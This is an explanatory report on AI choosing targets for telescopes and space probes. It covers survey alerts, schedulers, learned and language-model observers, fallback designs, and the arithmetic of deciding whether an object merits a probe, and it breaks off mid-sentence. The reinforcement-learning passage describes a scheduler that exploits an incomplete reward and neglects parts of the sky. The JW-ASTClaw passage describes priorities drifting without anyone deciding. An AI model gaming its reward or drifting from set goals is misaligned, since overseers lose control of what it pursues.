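# Space missions in which AI chooses the targets and sends the probes: feasibility and governance

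## From detecting an object to visiting it: the decisions involved

In some proposed space missions, artificial intelligence (AI) would choose the target and send the probe. Software would decide which objects that appear in the sky deserve attention, whether one merits a visit, and which spacecraft should go. People now make these decisions alone or share them with machines. No known system does all of this, but computers already find new objects, schedule telescopes and steer some spacecraft through the last phase before an encounter. Every active space mission in March 2025 still relied on human control, according to Stahl (2025) in *Exploration on autopilot*, an overview in the Planetary Society's magazine.

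Detecting objects and building spacecraft to visit them are further along than automating the decisions in between. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile officially began a ten-year survey of the sky in June 2026, as the Department of Energy's *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026) announced. The European Space Agency (ESA) is building Comet Interceptor, which will wait in space for a comet that nobody has yet found. ESA's *Comet Interceptor factsheet* (2022) gives a launch date of late 2028 or early 2029.

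### One object, from first image to last command

Suppose that one night in 2031 a survey telescope photographs a faint dot that will turn out to be an interstellar object, a body from outside the Solar System that passes through it once. Software determines whether the image shows anything new by comparing it with earlier ones. Where something has appeared, moved or changed, the software sends an alert, a machine-readable notice that other observatories can act on. Each night, the Rubin Observatory takes about 1,000 images and sends as many as 7 million alerts, according to Laser Focus World's *NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory begins capturing a ‘movie’ of the cosmos*.

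Without this processing, an object in an image can go unnoticed. On 1 July 2025 a network of robotic telescopes called ATLAS discovered the interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS. Rubin had photographed it on 20 June, but engineers were still testing the observatory and its data-processing software was not yet running. Colin Orion Chandler of the University of Washington and colleagues found the comet in those images only later, with software they built for the purpose, as Space.com reported in *Astronomers find interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS hiding in images*.

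Software next ranks the alerts by criteria that astronomers wrote, and astronomers choose from the top of the list. Most alerts concern objects that are no use to a mission planner, such as variable stars or catalogued asteroids. The imagined object ranks high because its motion does not fit an ordinary orbit, though a few nights of observations still allow a wide range of possible paths.

Further observation narrows that range. Astronomers usually request it, and at some observatories software called a scheduler decides where the telescope points next. A time-sensitive event, known as a target of opportunity, may interrupt the schedule. Spacecraft can also make these observations. In late 2025, ESA's JUICE and NASA's Europa Clipper, both on their way to Jupiter, observed 3I/ATLAS from opposite sides after the scientists in charge of their ultraviolet instruments informally coordinated the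 work. Engineers use the term "tasking" for giving an instrument or spacecraft a specific job.

Space agencies decide in committee whether to visit an object. ESA called for proposals in July 2018, selected Comet Interceptor in June 2019 and adopted it through its Science Programme Committee on 8 June 2022, according to ESA's *Mission Status & Plan*. That vote committed the agency to a spacecraft but did not choose the comet. ESA's *How to find the optimal closest approach distance for Comet Interceptor’s flyby* (2025) describes how the comet will be chosen. Engineers first check whether the craft can reach a candidate. The choice then has a deadline, because the craft needs time to travel, and at that point scientists will know only roughly how much gas and dust the comet gives off.

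Engineers also choose the spacecraft and its route, with software that searches through possible trajectories. Controllers on Earth order the departure.

Onboard software handles most of the encounter itself, within a plan that people wrote. Comet Interceptor may pass its comet at up to 70 km/s, and its flyby distance can be adjusted until shortly before the encounter. A closer pass gives sharper images and better samples of the gas, but it also raises the risk that dust will wreck the craft. In 1986 a dust particle hit ESA's Giotto probe at Halley's comet, damaged instruments and knocked the probe out of alignment. De Keyser and colleagues looked for a good distance by simulating a large number of flybys with different gas, dust and solar-wind conditions, and scoring each for scientific return and for risk. A computer can run the whole calculation, but the scoring depends on a prior judgement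 about how much risk the science justifies.

Somebody must also decide when to cut an observation short, call off a flyby or switch off an instrument. Engineers and mission managers make these decisions today. On 17 April 2026, for example, NASA shut down a particle detector on Voyager 1, launched in 1977, to save the probe's dwindling electricity.

### Automated and autonomous

A system is automated when it follows steps and rules that people fixed in advance, and autonomous when it chooses among actions in situations that nobody foresaw individually, within goals that people set. NASA makes a similar distinction. *Autonomous Systems* (Fong, 2018) describes automation as requiring command and control, such as a pre-planned set of instructions, and autonomy as the ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control.

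Spacecraft carry automated devices much like thermostats, which switch a heater on or off according to a thermometer. A telescope scheduler can make more complex decisions. *Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Chien and colleagues, 2019) describes how software at ALMA, a large array of radio dishes in Chile, picks half-hour blocks of observation according to the weather, each project's scientific priority and how near the project is to completion. The software chooses what the dishes do in situations for which nobody wrote specific instructions, such as a humid night with two projects half finished, but astronomers still decide what the observations are for.

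A system that set its own scientific goal would go beyond autonomy as defined above, because it would choose the purpose as well as the means. For example, software instructed only to learn how planets form might conclude that interstellar comets hold the best evidence, drop its current observations and request a probe. Engineers who argue for more autonomy generally ask for less than this. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2020), a paper from NASA centres and universities, calls for systems to "make and act on their own decisions as directed by mission teams".

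People in the field use these terms more loosely. Amini and colleagues count even the heater switch as a simple form of autonomy. They also describe Swift, a NASA satellite that detects gamma-ray bursts (brief, violent flashes from distant galaxies) and turns to observe them without waiting for instructions from the ground. By the stricter definition Swift is automated, because it follows conditions and routines that programmers fixed in advance, even though its behaviour looks like independent judgement.

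Autonomy may use AI, but the two are not the same, as Fong points out. A neural network that labels images may have no control over where any instrument points. A mission that is autonomous at one step may also not be autonomous at others. NASA's DART spacecraft, which struck the asteroid Dimorphos in 2022, steered itself through the whole final phase of its flight, but people had picked the asteroid.

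### Commands, delay and propellant

People control a distant spacecraft by sending it instructions over a radio link called the command uplink. Scientists want to observe and engineers want to keep the craft working, and both need its limited time, power and pointing. Amini and colleagues explain that planners on the ground resolve these conflicts and produce a time-ordered sequence of commands. Operators of the Deep Space Network, NASA's worldwide array of giant antennas, then convert the commands into bits, aim an antenna and transmit them, according to NASA JPL's *How Do We Communicate With Faraway Spacecraft* (2024).

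The signal and the reply both travel at the speed of light. NASA (2011) gives a delay of a little over a second to the Moon. For Mars, NASA's *Space Communications* gives 4 to 24 minutes, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits (light alone would take about 3 to 22 minutes to cover the distances it quotes). The figures below for Jupiter, Saturn and Uranus come from Internet in Space's *Space Latency Calculator*, and the one for Neptune is the time sunlight takes to reach it, according to NASA.

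| Destination | One-way delay | Shortest wait for a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | just over 1 second | about 2.5 seconds |
| Mars | 4 to 24 minutes | 8 to 48 minutes |
| Jupiter | 33 to 53 minutes | 1.1 to 1.8 hours |
| Saturn | 66 to 89 minutes | 2.2 to 3 hours |
| Uranus | 2.5 to 2.9 hours | 5 to 5.8 hours |
| Neptune | about 4 hours | about 8 hours |
| Voyager 1, November 2026 | 24 hours | 48 hours |

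Communication delays are most extreme for Voyager 1. In April 2024 engineers sent it commands to move a section of code away from damaged memory and waited nearly two days to learn that the repair had worked, according to NASA. When the probe stopped returning data again in November 2026, each exchange took two full days, and NASA said the diagnosis could take weeks or longer, according to International Business Times UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*.

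Even much shorter delays rule out live control of a fast flyby. If Comet Interceptor met its comet as far from Earth as the Sun is, a round-trip signal would take almost 17 minutes. At 70 km/s, the craft would cover about 70,000 km in that time.

Propellant sets the other limit. Engineers express it as delta-v, the total change of speed that a spacecraft can make with the propellant it carries. The rocket equation gives it:

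Δv = v × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here v is the speed of the engine's exhaust, m₀ the mass of the craft with its propellant and m₁ the mass without. With an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, typical of a chemical engine, a craft that is half propellant can change its speed by about 2.1 km/s. Doubling that change requires a craft that is three-quarters propellant. Because of the logarithm, the starting mass rises steeply as the change in speed grows. To cancel an approach speed of 52 km/s with the same engine, the craft would have to start out some 34 million times heavier than it ended, which is why probes can fly past a fast comet but cannot stop there.

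A well-chosen route can reduce the propellant a spacecraft needs. According to figures in Aerospace America, Europa Clipper left Earth at 6.4 km/s, and its planners used a flyby of Mars to bring it back past Earth at 11.6 km/s, the speed it needs to reach Jupiter. A much larger rocket could have sent it there directly.

### Three meanings of "launching a probe"

Sending a probe can mean redirecting a craft already in flight. Controllers send new commands, and the craft fires its engine to head for a different target. The hardware exists and the commands take only minutes to send, but the remaining delta-v permits only small detours, and the instruments were built for another job. The detour may also harm the original mission. Pointing instruments at a passing object is a much smaller step, which JUICE and Europa Clipper took when they observed 3I/ATLAS on their way to Jupiter.

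Sending a probe can also mean releasing a standby spacecraft that engineers built, and perhaps launched, before anyone knew its target. Comet Interceptor will wait near L2, a point 1.5 million km from Earth on the side away from the Sun. ESA practises choosing a target on real comets, which it calls virtual targets. If the spacecraft had been at L2 in August 2022, it could have flown past Comet C/2022 E3 (ZTF) on 12 February 2023, at 52 km/s. Half a year is fast for a space mission, but it comes after about a decade of design, construction and launch.

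Finally, it can mean launching a rocket from Earth, which requires a finished probe, the rocket itself, a launch site and the consent of the people who control them. In the past, astronomers have discovered new comets only months to a few years before their closest approach to the Sun, which ESA considers too little time to plan, build and launch a mission.

The difference strongly affects what a machine could do alone. Software with access to the command uplink would be physically able to redirect or release a craft, but not to put a rocket on a launch pad. A claim that AI might "launch a probe" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which of the three acts is meant.

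### Why remove the human, and on whose authority

Chien and Morris (2014), in *Space Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, list the usual reasons for wanting more autonomy: short windows of contact, long delays, limited bandwidth and too few operators. They add that almost every spacecraft needs some autonomy, if only as a backup for when contact fails. These reasons apply more to some steps than to others.

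The main reason to use machines for detection and ranking is the volume of data. A person who spent ten seconds on each of Rubin's 7 million nightly alerts would need more than two years, without sleep, to review a single night's alerts. For further observation, the main reason is speed, since a gamma-ray burst can fade before an astronomer has read the message. During an encounter, the main reasons are communication delay and limited bandwidth, which means that a system on board has to choose what to send. Stahl writes that one instrument on a Europa lander might gather 40 times more data in a minute than the lander could return in its lifetime.

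NASA's science directorate spent $2.4 billion running its missions during the 2010s. Stahl calculates that a 15% saving would have freed $360 million, enough to pay for DART, but the 15% is an illustration, not a measured effect of AI.

These arguments give the least support to letting AI decide whether to visit an object. A signal from Earth reaches L2 in five seconds, and a list of reachable comets is short enough for a committee to read. The case for AI would be stronger if a probe far from Earth detected an object itself and had only minutes to turn towards it.

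Questions of authority are also hardest to avoid at this step. Korsmeyer, in the NASA talk *Autonomous Operations*, treats autonomy as relative: "Autonomous from whom? for what purpose? and when?" Comet Interceptor will get one attempt, so whoever picks its comet gives up any comet found later, on behalf of the agencies that paid for the craft and the scientists who will work with its data. A committee makes such a choice under a mandate that others can question or withdraw. Software might reach the same answer sooner, but someone entitled to grant it that mandate would first have to do so. They would have little experience to go on. Stahl notes that AI methods are often opaque and difficult to test, and that engineers will probably have to try out future systems almost entirely in computer simulations.

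## How telescopes choose what to observe

Machines have chosen targets for telescopes for more than twenty years. Telescopes are a good place to test this because a poor choice usually wastes a few minutes of observing time, or at worst an unrepeatable night, and does not damage the instrument. The methods range from fixed thresholds to language models and differ mainly in how much people specify in advance.

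### Fixed triggers

NASA launched its Swift satellite in November 2004 to observe gamma-ray bursts, which last from milliseconds to minutes and leave an afterglow that fades quickly. Before Swift, astronomers typically began follow-up observations three to eight hours after a burst, according to Barthelmy, Barbier and colleagues in *The Burst Alert Telescope (BAT) on the Swift MIDEX Mission*. Swift carried a gamma-ray detector that watched about a ninth of the sky at once and two narrow-field telescopes, one for X-rays and one for ultraviolet and visible light. Its onboard software handled every step between detecting a burst and pointing the telescopes at it.

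The detector's computer compared the rate of incoming gamma rays with the rate it calculated for the background. Bursts vary so much that it applied hundreds of criteria at once. One criterion might be a jump lasting an eighth of a second at high energies, and another a rise over half a minute. When the rate met a criterion, the computer reconstructed an image of the sky from the shadow cast on the detector by a mask of some 52,000 lead tiles. The shadow depended on the direction of the source. If the image showed no new source, the satellite did not turn, to avoid wasting observing time on false alarms.

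A program called Figure of Merit then compared the new burst with the current observation. It considered the brightness of the bursts, the type of trigger and whether the telescopes could observe the position. If the new burst had more merit, the program requested a turn, and the spacecraft checked that the new direction was not too close to the Sun, the Moon or the edge of the Earth. The design called for a decision 14 seconds after the trigger and a 50-degree turn in 20 to 70 seconds. In practice, according to NASA, Swift needed about a minute to detect a burst, locate it and turn. In May 2005, it turned to a burst that had lasted 0.03 seconds and detected 11 X-ray photons from its afterglow, the first ever detected from a short burst.

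*The Swift Gamma-Ray Burst Mission* explains that ground staff could adjust the criteria for merit or add new ones, and that the software treated a position sent up from the ground exactly like the position of a burst that Swift had found itself. Between bursts, the satellite followed a table of observations from its operations centre.

Swift re-entered the atmosphere on 4 November 2026, after recording more than 2,000 bursts and making its last observation on 20 October (Smith, 2026, *Farewell Swift*). Katalyst Space had built a spacecraft called LINK to lift the satellite out of its decaying orbit. LINK launched in July 2026 but developed problems with communications and orientation control, and NASA and the company gave up the attempt.

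### Scoring every patch of sky

A survey telescope has to choose a target even when nothing special has happened. The Rubin Observatory uses software called the Feature-Based Scheduler, which Naghib, Yoachim and colleagues (2018) described in *A Framework for Telescope Schedulers*. It starts from features, measured or calculated quantities such as the brightness of the sky, the weather and how often the telescope has already covered each field. Formulas called basis functions turn the features into numbers that express how attractive an observation is in one respect. The scheduler does this for every combination of field and colour filter that is possible at that moment, and adds the results:

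score = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + w₃Φ₃ + …

Each Φ is a basis function and each w is its weight. The telescope observes the combination with the best score, the features change, and the scheduler calculates the scores again. It therefore doesn't need a fixed list for the night and can resume after clouds or another interruption.

People set the weights to reflect the survey's priorities, and changing the weights can change which field the telescope observes even when the sky is the same. Suppose field A scores 0.9 for sky quality and 0.2 for how much it needs another visit, while field B scores 0.6 and 0.7. With equal weights, B ranks higher, 1.3 to 1.1. If sky quality counts three times as much, A ranks higher, 2.9 to 2.5.

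Besides the score, the scheduler uses a decision tree to select the kind of observing to do, and it fixes the times for a few intensively studied fields in advance, according to *Tuning the Legacy Survey of Space and Time (LSST) Observing Strategy* (2023). *The Rubin Observatory Target-of-Opportunity System in the First Year of Operations* (2026) describes how alerts about targets of opportunity can interrupt the survey, using a strategy that a committee adopted beforehand for each type of event.

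Much simpler rules may do nearly as well. *The Impact of Observing Strategy on Cosmological Constraints with LSST* (2021) mentions AltSched, a scheduler that keeps the telescope pointed near the north–south line overhead, alternates between the northern and southern sky from night to night, and cycles through the filters. AltSched gave encouraging results in simulations.

Rubin's astronomers settled the observing priorities through a long consultation. *Optimization of the Observing Cadence for the Rubin Observatory Legacy Survey* (2021) describes how the observatory released families of simulated surveys, each varying one part of the strategy, and software to measure how well each simulation served a given kind of science. Researchers used these tools to argue for the strategy that suited their field, and the observatory incorporated their recommendations into new simulations.

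### Automatic follow-up of supernovae

Software can also learn from examples how to score targets. BTSbot, which Nabeel Rehemtulla of Northwestern University and colleagues presented in 2024, works on alerts from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey telescope in California. Its neural network uses small images of each new object and measurements such as its brightness to score how likely the object is to be a bright supernova or a similar explosion in another galaxy. When the score passes a threshold, the software requests a spectrum, which shows what kind of explosion it is. Astronomers used to review the candidates themselves every day. In October 2023, automated systems detected the supernova SN 2023tyk, selected it for follow-up, took its spectrum and classified it with no person involved.

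BTSbot's neural network scores candidates, and a fixed rule uses those scores to trigger observations. The network replaced the astronomers' daily sorting, but the survey's designers chose to collect bright supernovae and set the brightness that qualifies.

### Imitating past schedules

A scheduler can also learn by copying old schedules, without a written account of what makes a good observation. In *From Historical Schedules to On-Sky Control*, Hur, Drlica-Wagner and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network this way, a method known as behaviour cloning, and then let it run the 4-metre Blanco telescope in Chile. They describe this as the first time a learned scheduler has controlled a leading national observatory in real time.

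The old schedules came from the Dark Energy Survey, which used the Blanco telescope to map about 5,000 square degrees of the southern sky over six years. The team used 689 of the survey's 758 nights, leaving out those that followed a different strategy. It trained the network on 553 nights, containing 63,824 decisions, selected the best version using another 68, and tested it on the remaining 68. The team put all the decisions from a night in the same set because neighbouring decisions resemble each other, so testing the network on part of a night it had trained on would have overstated its performance.

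The team compared the network's predictions with the choices of another program, called obstac, which had selected the survey's exposures. In the University of Chicago's *First AI-driven telescope goes stargazing* (2026), Drlica-Wagner describes this as a comparison with what astronomers did. Neilsen, Annis and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dark Energy Survey's Observation Strategy, Tactics, and Exposure Scheduler* that obstac did not react to its own successes or failures. A survey scientist studied simulated runs and adjusted its algorithm by hand, so the network learned astronomers' judgement indirectly, through obstac.

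Before each exposure, the network receives a description of current conditions, called the state. It includes where the telescope points and with which filter, the positions of the Sun and Moon, the predicted sky brightness, the blurring measured over the last 15 minutes, and the survey's progress in each filter. For each possible patch of sky, it also includes how far the telescope would have to turn, how soon the patch will set and how much of the survey is finished there. The network scores 30,400 possible actions, one for each combination of 6,080 patches and five filters. Software then removes the actions that contain no unfinished field, and the telescope takes the highest-scoring action that remains. Training, which took only about half an hour on one processor, adjusted the network until it gave high probabilities to the actions obstac had taken.

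To judge the results, the team used a measure of data quality called the effective exposure time factor:

t_eff = η² × (0.9″ / FWHM)² × (b_dark / b)

Here η is the fraction of light that gets through the atmosphere, FWHM is the width of a star's blurred image in arcseconds (″), b is the brightness of the sky and b_dark is the brightness of a reference dark sky. A value of 0.75 means that a 100-second exposure is equivalent to 75 seconds under standard conditions. The equivalent time falls with the square of the blur width, so an increase from 0.9 to 1.2 arcseconds reduces it by 44%.

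The team first gave the network situations from the test nights and had it make one decision at a time. It chose the same filter as obstac 61.4% of the time and the same patch 24.3% of the time, the latter more than a thousand times the rate expected by chance. Its choice was within five degrees of obstac's in 81.3% of cases. Exact agreement was unlikely because obstac often treated neighbouring patches, or certain pairs of filters, as interchangeable. Data quality was 0.672 for both, but the network moved the telescope much less, by 1.65 degrees on average compared with 4.72 for obstac.

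The team then let the network schedule the test nights from start to finish in simulation, so each decision affected the options for the next. Average data quality was 6.9 ± 3.4% below obstac's. The loss was not measurable at the start of the night but reached about 13% by the end. The network's preference for short moves may explain this.

When the network makes single decisions, a mistake doesn't affect the next decision, because the next situation again comes from obstac's schedule. When it runs a whole night, each choice affects the situation it faces next. Because it rarely makes a long move, it can stay with a region of sky as that region sinks towards the horizon, where more air dims and blurs the starlight. The telescope also gets into positions that obstac would have left earlier. The network has fewer training examples of these, so further errors become more likely. Researchers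 call this compounding error. Hur and colleagues consider their results consistent with it but don't claim to have proved it.

Always taking the most probable action seems to make matters worse. In an invented example, the network gives a 60% probability to a long move, spread evenly over 100 distant patches, and 40% to a short one, spread evenly over four nearby patches. Each distant patch gets 0.6% and each nearby one 10%, so the telescope always stays close by, even though the network rates a long move as more likely. Hur and colleagues found a similar pattern. The moves implied by the network's probabilities as a whole were much like obstac's, but the moves it selected were not.

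On 24 June 2026 the network controlled the real telescope for the second half of the night. In 5.2 hours it took 149 exposures, with an average t_eff of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.26. The simulator reproduced this performance well. When the team replayed the night in simulation, the average t_eff was again 0.75, and 92% of the replay's combinations of field and filter matched ones observed on the sky.

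This agreement is limited evidence of how well the network performs. The team compared the network with a simulation of itself, and obstac did not observe under the same sky that night, so the 0.75 cannot show which of them is better. The weather was unusually good for the season, and a scheduler faces few hard decisions under a clear sky. Errors also have less time to build up in half a night than in a full one. In addition, t_eff does not measure how evenly a survey covers the sky, and the network was worse at this than obstac in the simulations. The University of Chicago reports two successful observing runs in the spring and summer, and Drlica-Wagner calls the performance "comparable to a human's ability". The paper's measurements cover a single half-night, and supporting that description would require measurements from cloudy nights and other seasons.

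### Learning from a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. It could therefore find a better strategy than the existing one, whereas a program that perfectly imitated obstac would only match it. Learning by trial and error on a real telescope could waste years of observing time, so researchers train these programs in simulators. One simulator, DeepSurveySim (Voetberg and Nord, 2023), calculates the positions of objects in the sky and chooses approximate values for atmospheric blurring and cloud cover based on the time of year.

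Naghib and colleagues used reinforcement learning only to find good weights for Rubin's scoring functions, which experts had designed. Others have used it to train programs that pick targets directly, in simulated observing campaigns. The Blanco team plans to combine imitation with rewards by training its network on variations of past nights that differ slightly from what obstac did. This would train the network to recover from its own decisions, which should reduce the loss that builds up through the night. In the review *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, Ting (2025) calls reinforcement learning for telescope operations promising but still developing.

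The reward has to cover everything the survey is meant to achieve, because the program may ignore whatever is left out. A program rewarded only for t_eff would tend to stay in the darkest, clearest part of the sky and neglect the rest of the map. With reinforcement learning, astronomers do not have to write the rules for choosing a field, but how they define the goal matters more.

### Language models in simulated surveys

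A large language model can read information that a scoring function cannot use, such as a technician's note that a camera has failed. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) organised the competition described in *The Agentic Observer Hackathon* to test how useful this ability is. In October 2026, teams built systems to run an invented survey that measures the spectra of stars and galaxies. The systems chose where to point the telescope, which targets to measure and for how long, while coping with bad weather, urgent requests, broken instruments and lost data. The organisers ran 102 teams' entries on four new campaigns, each with about 30,000 targets and lasting 128 to 214 nights.

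They scored every campaign with the same formula:

S = ΣC − 50N − 200(1 − J) + R

ΣC is the total value of the targets observed, N is the number of compulsory targets left unfinished, J measures how evenly the system covered the sky, and R is the total points for urgent requests and fault reports. One target can add at most 2.04 points to ΣC, so missing a compulsory target cancels out the points from about 25 good observations. The organisers set these values for every system.

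The winner scored 33,576. The median score was 27,047, almost the same as that of the better of the organisers' two reference programs, and 46 teams beat both. All six leading systems relied on human-written planners in ordinary code, using established methods such as linear programming, which finds the best way to divide a limited resource. Language models selected strategies, made weekly plans or extracted facts from the observatory's log. The code checked the models' output and fell back on rules if it was unusable. The use of language models in the best systems does not prove that they helped, because only systems that used them in at least two stages could win an award.

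A further test gives a better idea of how much language models contributed. The organisers ran the 27 highest-ranked systems with and without access to one. In one task, a noisy log in three languages recorded failures of a guide camera. Access raised the score by a median of about 3,400 points in 25 paired comparisons. Three systems gained between 64,000 and 72,000 points, because they correctly reported 69 to 86 faults with a language model and at most four without. The six leaders still scored between 26,000 and 33,000 points without one, because the fault also spoiled the exposures and their numerical methods could detect it that way. The median effect was about +400 points in a task with subtler faults and about −100 points in one with maintenance notices that kept changing. Language models therefore helped most where a system had no other way of finding out what had gone wrong.

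The organisers also changed the survey to see whether the same systems would still rank highest. They compared the old and new rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| What changed | Rank correlation with the final ranking |
|---|---|
| Climate | 0.85 |
| Number of targets, with more faults and data loss | 0.87 |
| Scientific priorities and scoring rules | 0.38 |

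The new priorities more than doubled the share of compulsory targets, multiplied the penalty for missing one by five and penalized every false fault report. The systems could read the new values, yet many that had done well before fell far down the ranking. Each system ran only once per task, so luck played some part, but the same was true of the other two changes, which barely affected the ranking. Because several settings changed together, it is impossible to tell which of them caused the drop. An observatory therefore can't use a scheduler's success under one set of priorities to predict much about how it will do under another.

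These results come from a simplified simulation in which the telescope turns and the instrument reads out its data instantly. Wang and colleagues note that a real observatory would have to calibrate the model against its own instruments and weather.

### Language models at real telescopes

In April 2026, Chinese astronomers put a language model in charge of a working solar telescope at Ganyu, on the coast of eastern China (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *JW-ASTClaw*). Since the telescope always observes the Sun, the system mainly decides what to measure, in which wavelength and how often.

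A language model decides how the telescope observes, using reports from three programs. One checks the images for damage from wind or cloud, one tracks clouds with an all-sky camera, and one looks for active regions on the Sun that may produce flares. The model combines these reports and resolves conflicts between them. For example, if cloud is approaching while a region looks likely to flare, it can switch to rapid observation and schedule a pause for when the cloud arrives. Other software translates the decision into commands for the telescope's seven subsystems. The older control system could only distinguish clear skies from cloudy ones and had no automatic response to flares.

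The station's network connection is unreliable, so the designers planned for the language model to fail:

| Level | What runs the telescope |
|---|---|
| 0 | A language model on a remote server |
| 1 | A smaller language model at the station, with plain data summaries from the three programs |
| 2 | The older rule-based system |
| 3 | People |

The system switches to level 1 after three failed attempts to reach the remote model and returns to level 0 after one success. The designers have not yet measured how well the local model performs, because the station lacks the hardware for it. The rule-based system is much better tested, having run the telescope for two and a half years.

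Every command also has to pass six layers of protection, from restrictions on the language model's output to mechanical stops on the telescope. These layers make it hard for an invented or faulty command to damage the instrument, but they check commands only against physical and technical limits, so a safe command can still waste a clear morning. The layers therefore don't fully support Tong and colleagues' conclusion that the system can never become less capable than the automation it replaced.

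The published tests assessed the system's perception more than its choice of observations. Most used archived data from before the deployment. The cloud program found every case of cloud on ten dates without a false alarm, and the flare program counted 102 active regions where the official American list had 100. The system also carried out all the test commands correctly. None of the tests compared the observations the language model chose with those the old rules would have chosen, which would be needed to show that the model improves the science.

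Astronomers have a larger role in StarWhisper, another Chinese system. It plans observations, controls telescopes and processes the images, but astronomers review its plans, according to Wang and colleagues.

### Who sets the goal

The systems differ widely in method, but in each case the purpose of the observations came from outside the machine.

| System | What the machine chose | Where the goal came from | Evidence |
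|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | Whether to leave its current target for a new burst | Criteria programmed by the mission team | Almost 22 years in orbit |
| Rubin's scheduler | The next field and filter | Scoring functions and weights, after wide consultation | Routine operation |
| BTSbot | Which candidates should get a spectrum | The survey's definition of a bright explosion | Routine operation |
| Blanco network | The next field and filter | Six years of schedules made by obstac | Simulations and one half-night |
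| Hackathon systems | Pointings, targets, exposure times, fault reports | The organisers' scoring formula | Simulation only |
| JW-ASTClaw | What to measure on the Sun, and when | The observatory's scientific objectives | Deployment, with tests mostly on archived data |

Swift was automated in the strict sense and most of the others are autonomous, but none of them chose a scientific goal.

Two cases come closer to the line than the table suggests. The Blanco network had no written goal and learned one imperfectly from examples. Obstac was meant to gather good data and cover the sky evenly. The network gathered nearly as much good data but covered the sky less evenly, producing a slightly different survey that no astronomer had asked for. JW-ASTClaw has no fixed formula for weighing a possible flare against an hour of routine measurements. People state the objectives in general terms, and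 the language model decides case by case how to balance them. It also reports which advice it followed, and the three programs then give more weight to the experience behind accepted advice and less to the experience behind rejected advice. Over months, the system's priorities could shift without anyone deciding to change them.

Setting a goal would mean changing the score itself. Suppose Rubin's scheduler changed its score to favor interstellar objects over distant galaxies, and spent more time looking for them low in the twilight sky. At present, people initiate such changes. They add a scoring function or a new kind of observation, simulate the full ten-year survey, measure what each branch of astronomy would gain or lose, and make a recommendation. Software could plausibly do the first three steps. The recommendation is harder to hand over because observing time is limited, so a gain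 for one group of astronomers is usually a loss for another.

Even a better telescope scheduler could not decide on a space mission. It uses a score to compare exposures that take seconds or minutes and that a telescope can usually repeat. The score does not account for what scientists would learn from a close visit to an object, or for the later targets that a spacecraft gives up by going there.

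## Judging that an object merits a probe

Sending a spacecraft to the wrong object wastes far more than pointing a telescope at the wrong patch of sky. The owners lose the craft, the few hundred million dollars that even a small mission costs, and the chance to visit any of the other objects the craft could have reached.

In principle, the probe should go if

p × V − C > W

Here p is the probability that the object is what it seems to be, V is the scientific value of visiting it if so, C is the cost of going, and W is the value of keeping the probe for something else. Suppose a visit to a real interstellar object is worth 100 points, astronomers are 60% sure the candidate is one, and C is 10 points. Going is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 points. If W is 55, the probe should stay where it is.

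For a standby spacecraft, the agency has already paid for the hardware, so C is small and W matters most.

### False alarms

Worthwhile targets are rare, so p is much lower than a test's accuracy suggests. Suppose that 100 of a million candidates (1 in 10,000) deserve a visit. A test correctly flags 99% of those (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (its false-positive rate). Anything it flags goes on to a second test of the same quality, and then to a third.

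| Test | Worthwhile objects still flagged | Other objects still flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| Second | 98 | 100 | about 50% |
| Third | 97 | 1 | about 99% |

After one test, 99% of the flags are wrong because ordinary objects far outnumber worthwhile ones. Two more tests solve the problem, but only if their errors are independent. If 1,000 of the 9,999 false alarms come from a single cause that affects every test, such as a wrong estimate of the object's distance, more tests won't remove them. About 8% of flags are then correct after the second test and 9% after the third, and further tests barely help.

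Two neural networks trained on the same catalogue can make the same error, as can two analyses of the same images. So a spectrum from a different telescope is a better second test than running another program on the first telescope's images.

### Waiting for a better target

W depends on which targets will appear later. In the simplest case, there is one probe, targets appear one at a time, and each target's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A target that is skipped cannot be chosen later.

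If exactly one more target will come, it will be worth 0.5 on average, so the probe should accept the present one if its value is above 0.5. If two more will come, the owners can work backwards. They would take the first of the two if it was above 0.5, which happens half the time and yields 0.75 on average. Otherwise they would get the last one, worth 0.5 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.625, and the present target has to beat that. In general, a threshold t with some number of targets to come becomes (1 + t²)/2 with one more:

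| Targets still to come | Accept the present one above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.695 |
| 10 | 0.861 |

Planners of real missions don't know how many targets will come. If the chance of another one appearing before the craft fails is only 80%, the first threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.4. Better surveys raise the thresholds by finding more targets. Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb (2025), in *The Loeb Scale*, expect the Rubin Observatory to raise discoveries of interstellar objects from three in a decade to perhaps one every few months, although a probe could reach only some of them. Planners of ESA's Comet Interceptor face the same choice with comets.

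A computer can work out such thresholds easily. The difficulty is in giving very different objects a value on one scale.

### The Loeb scale

The Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb and his co-authors have proposed a score for how artificial an interstellar object looks, which is much narrower than its scientific value. They modelled it on the Torino scale, which rates asteroids from 0 to 10 by their chance of hitting the Earth and the energy of the impact (Eldadi et al.).

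Level 0 of the scale, labelled "insignificant", is for objects that fit known natural phenomena. Levels 1 to 3 are for objects with increasingly unexplained features. At Level 4, astronomers should formally consider a technological origin and observe the object intensively. Levels 5 to 7 are for suspected technology, first inactive and then active. Levels 8 to 10 are for confirmed technology, ranked by whether it will hit the Earth and how much damage it would do.

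Trivedi and Loeb (2025), in *Quantitative Mapping of the Loeb Scale*, turned the levels into a formula. Seven inputs each run from 0 (natural) to 1 (extremely anomalous), and the score is

S = Σ wᵢmᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼmᵢmⱼ

The first sum is a weighted total of the inputs m, as in Rubin's scheduler. The second adds a bonus when two anomalies occur together, with small weights of 0.01 to 0.05 for eight chosen pairs. Trivedi and Loeb applied it to the three known interstellar objects:

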